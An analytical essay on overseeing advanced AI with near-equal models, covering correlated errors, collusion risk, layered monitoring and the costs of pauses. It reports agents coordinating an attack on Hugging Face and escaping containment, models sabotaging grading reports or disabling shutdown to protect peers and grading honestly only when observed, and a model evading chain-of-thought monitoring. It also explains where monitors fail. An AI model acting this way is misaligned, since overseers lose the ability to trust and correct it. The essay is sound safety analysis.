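Replacing the overseer every month or two keeps the capability gap small, but an overseer of similar ability, such as last month's model, may approve a mistake because it would have made the same one. It may also side with the new model or depend on logs and tests that other AI systems wrote. Ruling out scheming in a capable model is also difficult.

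### Shared mistakes

Take two overseers that each miss 10% of the flaws in a model's code. If their errors are independent, only 1% of the flaws get past both. If they miss exactly the same flaws, 10% get past both and the second overseer adds nothing. Most real pairs probably fall somewhere in between:

share of flaws both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share of flaws each overseer misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Even with a correlation of 0.25, 3.25% of flaws get past both overseers, more than three times as many as with independent errors. At 0.5, the figure is 5.5%.

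A reviewer can also share mistakes with the model it reviews. If a model gets 10% of its programs wrong because it misunderstands a software library, a reviewer with the same misunderstanding will approve all of the faulty programs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because two very accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), corrects for this:

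CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement on a multiple-choice question is the product of the probabilities that the two models give to each option, summed over the options. The overall observed agreement is the average over all the questions. Two models that choose different wrong answers therefore count as disagreeing. The chance agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options.

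For example, if there are four options and each model gives the correct one an average probability of 70%, the chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3) / 3, or 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a CAPA of 0.12 / 0.48, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The researchers also asked the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

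All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. It was generally weaker for the larger judges.

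Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who favour candidates like themselves. But the result can occur without favouritism, because a judge that has learned the same false fact as the model it is marking will mark the false answer as correct.

Similarity also mattered when a weaker model trained a stronger one. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model improved more on tasks where its mistakes differed more from the weaker model's, because a less similar model can provide more information that the stronger one lacks. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

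The researchers then compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this. If the trend has continued, today's models of similar ability share more blind spots than such models did a few years ago. However, all the models tested date from before February 2025, and similar mistakes on multiple-choice questions may be a poor predictor of similar mistakes in reviewing a large program.

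*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. Models of similar size agreed more often, as did models from the same developer or with the same basic design. Size is only a rough stand-in for ability, but this suggests that an older, smaller overseer would share fewer of the newest model's mistakes, although it would also make more of its own.

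That can still be worthwhile when the developer already has one capable overseer. Suppose last month's model misses 10% of flaws. If the developer adds another model of similar ability that also misses 10%, and the two models' misses have a correlation of 0.75, then 7.75% of flaws get past both. If the developer instead adds a two-year-old model that misses 25%, but independently, only 2.5% get past both. With these invented numbers, the old model is the better addition unless its misses have a correlation above about 0.4 with those of last month's model.

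### Taking the other model's side

An overseer might also recognise a problem and not report it. In the largest known case of cooperation between AI systems, the agents weren't overseers, but some were copies of a model that companies now use to check other models.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which later monitored Astra in OpenAI's tests.

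Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they hoped to learn how to fool the program that scored them. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been in contact for at least four hours soon took part.

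Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. Agents also often understood messages that seemed to lack the necessary context. METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. If so, last month's model might pick up a hint from the new model that a person or a much older model would miss.

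However, the agents were all trying to pass the same test, whereas a monitor doesn't share such a goal with the model it watches. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. METR didn't investigate whether this training caused their behaviour, but if it did, different training might prevent it.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes experiments that are closer to oversight. Researchers gave a model an ordinary job, such as grading another model's work, in a setting where a bad result would lead to the other model's shutdown. They let the model learn about its past interactions with the other model, but never asked it to protect that model. All eight models tested sometimes protected the peer, for example by introducing errors into their reports or disabling the shutdown process. The models did this even for peers that had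 been uncooperative, but more often for cooperative ones, at rates of up to 99%.

Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the instructions didn't mention protecting peers. In some cases, the grader appeared to mark accurately when it thought people were watching, then changed the scores when it thought they weren't. A developer that checked its overseer only when observation was obvious would miss this.

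The cause is unclear. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". In a replication, four models protected a human employee from dismissal about as much as they protected an AI from shutdown, which supports the first explanation. Elsewhere in the replication, smaller models in one family tended to protect peers more than larger ones. So a weaker overseer isn't necessarily stricter, though it may be worse at hiding what it has done.

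These experiments made the consequences for the peer very clear. A monitor that reads an anonymous transcript and decides whether to alert a person has much less reason to protect anyone. The results are a good reason to give an overseer no information about whose work it is judging or what will happen if it reports a problem.

### When AI systems build the checks

METR's investigation shows how hard it can be to keep the checker separate from the model it checks. Three investigators had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They had to delegate much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident.

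METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, Sol described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. METR had a second copy of Sol review the case, and it wrote that the first might have made the action sound too worrying, partly because the other agents had approved it. METR found no case in which Sol lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. It also found ordinary mistakes, such as missing data. It can be hard to tell whether an overseer shares an agent's point of view, is deliberately cooperating with it or is being careless.

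A company that uses AI to write its safety software has this problem continually. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues discuss their review of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming because it lacked the necessary abilities. They warn of "circularity", because the company uses AI to build, evaluate and interpret the systems meant to constrain AI. A misaligned model could weaken those systems during its normal work, and a more capable successor could exploit the weaknesses months or years later.

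If another AI system checks the evaluators, someone has to check that system too. The chain of checks has to end in something the developer can trust without relying on another AI system to check it, such as a short program that people have read in full.

Barrett and colleagues rate the plausibility of this kind of deliberate weakening as low to moderate, but rising. They describe possible routes to harm rather than observed events. They consider another route, which doesn't require a misaligned model, highly plausible unless a company has robust oversight. In that scenario, as a model does good work, staff give it more independence and check it less, until nobody understands the system well enough to notice when it goes wrong. An overseer of similar ability may make this more likely, because it is right often enough for people to stop checking.

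A shared component can undo much of the benefit of having separate overseers. Suppose two overseers with independent errors each miss 10% of the bad actions they can see, but both read the same AI-written log, which leaves out 5% of bad actions. Both overseers miss all of the omitted actions and 1% of the rest, so about 6% of bad actions get past them, compared with 1% if the log were complete.

Replacing a month-old overseer with a two-year-old one wouldn't help if both read the same log. Circular dependence is therefore a risk with any capability gap, and the risk grows as AI does more of a company's engineering.

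### Making the overseer more independent

The most obvious remedy for shared mistakes is to use an overseer from another developer. This should help somewhat, since models from the same developer agree on more wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compares the wrong answers of 37 models and finds a major split between proprietary and open-source ones. A company with a closed model might therefore get a more independent overseer by choosing an open-weight model than by choosing a rival's closed one.

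But models from different developers still make many similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate the problem for oversight, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, and the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. Still, the suggested causes of the correlations, such as training on much of the same internet text, apply to oversight too.

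A different training method might help more than a different architecture. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that alternative architectures such as Mamba may not make models' mistakes diverse enough. Mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that instruction training contributes to it. None of these studies shows that changing this training makes a model a better overseer. That would require making a model's mistakes less similar to other models' without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call a difficult open problem.

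Separate incentives, like the opposing goals in debate, are meant to stop the overseer from cooperating with the model it oversees. A developer can reward the overseer for finding real faults and penalise it for false alarms, without rewarding it for the other model's success. In the oversight games that Engels and colleagues ran, models competed even against copies of themselves when told to.

The July incident is a reason not to rely on this too much. Each agent had its own task and score, yet some gave up their chance of success to help the group. But none stood to gain by reporting another, so the incident didn't test opposed incentives. The peer-preservation experiments didn't either, because the graders were told to mark accurately but had no special training that rewarded them for it. The important experiment is to repeat those tests with overseers trained to catch other models' faults.

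Narrower tasks give an overseer less opportunity to help another model. A developer could ask it whether one change sends customer data outside the company, rather than whether the whole project is safe. The developer could then check the answer and mix in test cases more easily, and the overseer wouldn't need to know which model wrote the change. Narrowing the task doesn't remove shared mistakes, since Goel and colleagues found them on very narrow questions. It also gives up part of the reason for choosing last month's model, which was that it could understand the whole project.

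None of these remedies breaks the circular dependence on AI-written logs and tests. To break it, a developer needs some records and checks that its models can't change, and people who understand them.

### What would show that a near-equal is safe to use

To test for shared mistakes, a developer could collect 1,000 real flaws in the newest model's work and see which ones each overseer misses. Two overseers that each miss 10% would both miss about 10 of the same flaws if their errors were independent, and 100 if their errors were identical. A result close to 10 would be good evidence that the second overseer is worth having. The developer should include flaws that users or outside researchers discovered months later, because a collection limited to flaws the developer already knew how to find would leave out the developer's blind spots.

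To test for cooperation, the developer could give an overseer the same transcripts with different labels. The labels could vary the stated author (a copy of the overseer, a rival's model or a person) and the stated consequence of a bad verdict (shutdown or nothing). The verdicts should stay the same, even when the overseer has reason to think nobody is watching. But 300 trials without a change would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate of changed verdicts is below about 1%. Over 100,000 reviews, the overseer could still excuse nearly 1,000 faults. The trials would also have to look like the overseer's normal work, so that it didn't recognise them as tests.

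To test for circular dependence, people could use a separate, simple system to record a sample of the new model's actions, then compare those records with the logs the overseer reads. They could also run known bad actions through the whole process, from log to final alert, to find failures that a test of the overseer alone would miss.

A pass would apply only to the models and software tested, so the developer would have to repeat the testing each time it adopted a new overseer.

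## What it costs to design for large gaps, or to keep gaps small

A developer that adopts a new overseer every month has to repeat those tests every month. Keeping an old overseer avoids most of that work, but the developer then has to limit the newest model to tasks that overseer can check. Either way, the developer spends time and money that a less careful rival may not spend.

### The price of a weak overseer

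Suppose the company has its two-year-old model review the newest model's code. The old model is probably cheap to run, but the company has to make up for its weakness, perhaps by letting it think for longer or by having the new model explain every line. These measures can take a lot of computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, for example, the honest debater may need about 20 times as many steps as it takes to solve the problem.

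Reviews also cause delays. In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor reviewed its internal agents' work within 30 minutes of completion, according to IT Brief UK. That is too late to stop a harmful action, and checking actions before agents take them would require a faster system. If an agent takes 500 actions in a job and waits ten seconds for approval each time, the job takes 83 minutes longer. Requiring approval for only the 20 actions that would be hardest to undo cuts the wait to about three minutes, but someone has to identify those actions in advance.

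False alarms take up people's time. OpenAI's monitoring system raised about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of coding runs in its first five months, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing it. That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team can handle. If a weaker monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of 20 million runs over the same period, the team would get about 133 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, they would keep four people busy full time. If it wrongly flagged 1%, the company would need about 42 people.

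The largest loss may be the work the company never does. If the old model can follow 70 of every 100 tasks, the company has to find another way to review the remaining 30, split them into smaller pieces or give them up. Those 30 are probably the hardest tasks, which are the main reason to build a new model. The loss also grows with each release, because the new models can do more while the old one can't approve any more than before.

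Google DeepMind's objection to large-gap design is mainly about these costs. It argues that less predictable progress needs wider safety margins, until protection becomes economically infeasible. Suppose a company leaves a margin by using only models that score below the best it could build. If the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, a margin of 5 points puts the company about four months behind, and 15 points puts it about 13 months behind. The company might survive being four months behind, but at 13 months it would probably lose most of the customers who pay for the best model available.

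However, a company doesn't need the same margin for every task. It could let its best model help customers write reports while keeping it away from the company's own training code. The objection is strongest for work that is very valuable and very dangerous, such as AI research, where companies will be least willing to hold a model back.

### The monitorability tax

A company can also make the overseen system easier to check, for example by running a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI calls the cost of doing this the monitorability tax.

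A larger model does more calculation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. OpenAI therefore expected larger models to be harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal ability. In its experiment, it compared models of different sizes that had the same average score on three tests of science, mathematics and programming.

Suppose a company runs a large model that reasons briefly, and has some extra computing power available. It could let that model reason a little longer, or switch to a smaller model that reasons much longer. OpenAI found that the smaller model would be far easier to monitor, but slightly less capable than the large model reasoning longer. Switching would also use more computing power than the company's original plan.

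The size of the tax depends on which models the company compares. In a made-up example, the smaller model costs a tenth as much per token as the larger one but needs 15 times as many tokens, so it costs 1.5 times as much to run. If it also writes three times as fast, each answer takes five times as long. OpenAI leaves waiting time out of its comparison, though it accepts that this may matter to some users. It also tested capability on the same kinds of task it had used in training, so the tax could be higher or lower on unfamiliar work.

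A developer can get some of the same benefit with less extra reasoning by asking a model follow-up questions only when something looks suspicious. Training may help too. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* worked on both ordinary and deliberately damaged models, and helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. If it also works on the largest models, a company could keep its large model and reduce the tax.

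Some disadvantages of choosing a safer design are harder to avoid. Astra reportedly uses a looped design. If that design makes a model more capable for the same money, a company that rejects it to keep its model's reasoning readable is at a disadvantage against competitors that use it.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might have to accept a "monitorability tax" to deploy more capable models safely. But in November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it said was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI doesn't seem to have a plan to fix this, though he thinks monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular sabotage attempts for now. OpenAI did apply its strongest safeguards yet to the new model. The company seems more willing to pay for extra monitoring than to give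 up capability for a model that is easier to monitor.

### Saving money on monitoring

OpenAI keeps the cost of monitoring down by using its more expensive overseers on only some of the work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four automated layers, followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* explain how these stages work together.

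| Layer | What it does | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity | Most monitored work |
| Reviewer model | Reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Whatever the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| Investigating agent | Reads the full history and can run code to examine evidence | Whatever the reviewer flags |
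| Automated investigation | Compares the transcript with network logs and other records | Suspicious cases in sensitive work |

The probes are small classifiers that use much less compute than a reviewer model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that such probes can detect reward hacking, or cheating to earn a reward, efficiently and in real time. OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as much as possible, even if they raise many false alarms, because the reviewer model can dismiss those.

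Suppose the probes flag 10% of the work, and the reviewer reads all of that plus a twentieth of the rest. It then reads 14.5% of the work, about 85% less than if it read everything, but it also catches fewer bad actions. If the probes flag 80% of bad actions and the reviewer recognises 90% of those it reads, the two together catch about 73%, compared with 90% if the reviewer read everything.

OpenAI is still studying whether its probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it adds the random 5%. If the probes miss some kind of bad action completely, the reviewer has a 5% chance of seeing any one instance and a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 20. Random checks can therefore reveal repeated bad behavior, but they are unlikely to stop a single action that does permanent harm.

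OpenAI skips the probes for its frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal coding agents, and sends everything to the reviewer. It therefore gives up the largest saving on some of its riskiest work, though it still uses the investigating agent only when the reviewer flags something. This seems sensible, but monitoring will get more expensive as AI does more of the company's research.

The harm from too little monitoring can outweigh the burden of running more. The Hugging Face attack began in cybersecurity tests where OpenAI wasn't running its misalignment monitors. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been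 published. The system also caught a live incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment. The company had found the problem within minutes, but fixing it took much longer.

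### What a pause costs

OpenAI had already paused in August, when it stopped training Astra for two weeks and kept a larger run on hold while it added safeguards. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Altman also said that OpenAI had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring, which presumably left less for making models more capable.

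At 14 ECI points a year, the best models gain only about half a point in two weeks, far less than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's scores. But models have held the top ECI score for a median of seven weeks, so a two-week pause can use up more than a quarter of a typical lead. OpenAI may have lost some sales by pausing, but Astra still had the highest score when OpenAI released it in early September.

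A rival can sometimes make a lot of progress in two weeks. In October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #192* that Carbon topped a new version of the Artificial Analysis index and looked like a large improvement, though people couldn't use it yet.

Longer delays are harder to absorb. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, acknowledges that its safety requirements slow model releases.

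A company can also slow its own progress by not using a model internally. In July, OpenAI took an internal model offline to build new safeguards. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon said this came "at expense to internal acceleration", in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. The more AI speeds up research, the more such a pause sets a company back. If a model doubles a company's pace and the company works without it for four weeks, it ends up two weeks behind where it would have been. Pauses will therefore cause longer delays as models become more dangerous.

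Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for this condition is that if a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careless one may build the most dangerous system first. But the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were about 2 ECI points apart in September, so no company is likely to have a significant lead for long. If every company adopted the condition, hardly any would ever have to pause. The condition is also least likely to be met in a close race, when companies have the least time to check their overseers.

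### Limiting the gap instead

A developer can limit the capability gap by slowing or stopping training when the gap reaches a set size. This demands more of the developer than assuming that progress will be smooth.

One way to keep gaps small is to test models at fixed intervals during training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes tracking how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour during training, and using the results to help decide whether to continue or change a run. Suppose a 90-day run raises a model's score by 6 points and includes six evenly spaced tests, so the model gains about a point between tests. If training stops for two days for each test, the run takes 102 days, or 13% longer. The developer could save time by continuing to train during the tests, but when the results arrived, the model would be slightly more capable than the version tested.

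Testing at fixed intervals of capability or computing power would be safer than testing on fixed dates. If progress became three times as fast, a test every 15 days would allow gains of three points between tests rather than one.

Another way to keep the gap small is to upgrade the overseer first. The developer would deploy a new model only after approving a recent enough model to oversee it. If a developer can build a new model every two months but needs three months to approve an overseer, it has to cut its releases from six a year to four. It could recover some of those releases by hiring more people to do the checks, unless the checks depend on months of experience with a model. If the developer can't find a recent model it trusts, it can't release any new models under this rule.

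The developer could also require a safety case before training continues. OpenAI's November post describes safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to its next stage. In the same month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work will complement those safety cases. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert safeguards, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

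That is a serious investigation, but four months is about two and a half times the median period at the top of the ECI. Such an investigation can run alongside training, but if training had to wait for each report, a company acting alone would almost certainly lose its lead.

That is why some people want companies to slow down together. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

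A company that slows down to keep gaps small falls behind its rivals unless they slow down too. Suppose all the leading companies slowed from 14 ECI points of progress a year to 7. A two-year-old overseer would then be 14 points behind the newest model instead of 28, and no company would fall behind another. If only one company slowed down, its overseers would still be closer to its newest model, but after a year it would be 7 points behind its rivals, which is six months of progress at the normal rate.

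Slowing down together would also make people wait longer for whatever medicines, software or scientific results the faster models would have produced. Weighing that delay against a lower risk of disaster is a value judgement, and the people waiting may not be the ones who would benefit most from the extra safety.

Any agreement also depends on the cooperation of everyone who could take the lead. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz sees a growing consensus for slowing down, but thinks new models from Google and Meta may complicate it. Even willing companies may do less than they promise. Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements fall short of that. He still welcomes them because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

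Gap limits are easier to agree on than to check. A company could report that its newest model is 5 points ahead of its overseer while using a stronger, unannounced model internally. Evaluators inside the company could catch this if they had access to every model in use, so pacing depends heavily on how much access they get.

### A simple decision rule

The following rule is an illustration, with invented numbers. A large-gap design is worth its cost if

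cost < p × (f₁ − f₂) × L

Here p is the chance that the gap is large, f₁ is the chance that an ordinary design fails across a large gap, f₂ is the chance that the large-gap design fails across one, and L is the loss from a failure. For simplicity, this assumes that the two designs work equally well across a small gap.

Suppose p is 10% and the large-gap design cuts the chance of failure from 90% to 50%. The benefit is 0.10 × 0.40, or 4% of the loss. If a failure would cost $10 billion, the company should be willing to spend up to $400 million on the design. A dollar figure means little for an AI takeover, but the design still makes one 4 percentage points less likely.

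Suppose the design slows the company down and a less careful rival takes the lead. If this makes the rival 5 percentage points more likely to cause the same loss, the design saves 4% of that loss in expectation but adds 5%, so it wouldn't be worth using even if it were free.

This calculation slightly flatters the design, because preventing one company's failure helps less if another company may cause the same disaster anyway. If the rival's chance of causing it starts at 20%, and the two companies' failures are independent, the totals are:

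| | Ordinary design | Large-gap design |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails because of a large gap | 9% | 5% |
| The rival causes the loss | 20% | 25% |
| At least one of these happens | 27.2% | 28.8% |

With these numbers, the large-gap design makes things worse if it raises the rival's chance by more than about 3.4 points.

The same method works for limiting the gap. If limits cut the chance of a large gap from 10% to 3%, the company's chance of failure falls from 9% to 2.7% even with an ordinary design, which is a larger benefit than the large-gap design provided. Adding the large-gap design would cut the chance of failure to 1.5%, so the design would now be worth only 1.2% of the loss. Effective limits therefore make a large-gap design harder to justify, but they may slow the company down more than the design would, and their effect on rivals counts against them in the same way.

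It is hard to say whether 5 points is realistic. A two-week pause seems very unlikely to raise the chance of disaster that much. Running 13 months behind for years might do so, if the companies that took the lead were much less careful. The number also depends on whether the leading company's choices affect what whichever company is ahead does to prevent a disaster, or only which company is ahead.

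A company has an interest in believing that its rivals are less careful, because that gives it a reason not to slow down. If it uses this reason, it should have to name the rival and say how much sooner that rival would reach a dangerous level of capability. Outsiders could then check at least some of the claim.

Rivals can also respond by becoming more careful. Altman made his pledge on outside evaluators in response to Anthropic's, and although the result was weaker than he promised, OpenAI now has four assessors that it didn't have before. If a company's large-gap design led its rivals to adopt something similar, and this cut their chance of causing the loss by 2 percentage points, the benefit in the simple calculation would rise from 4% of the loss to 6%. A developer can make this more likely by publishing its methods and what they cost to run, so that rivals can copy them cheaply.
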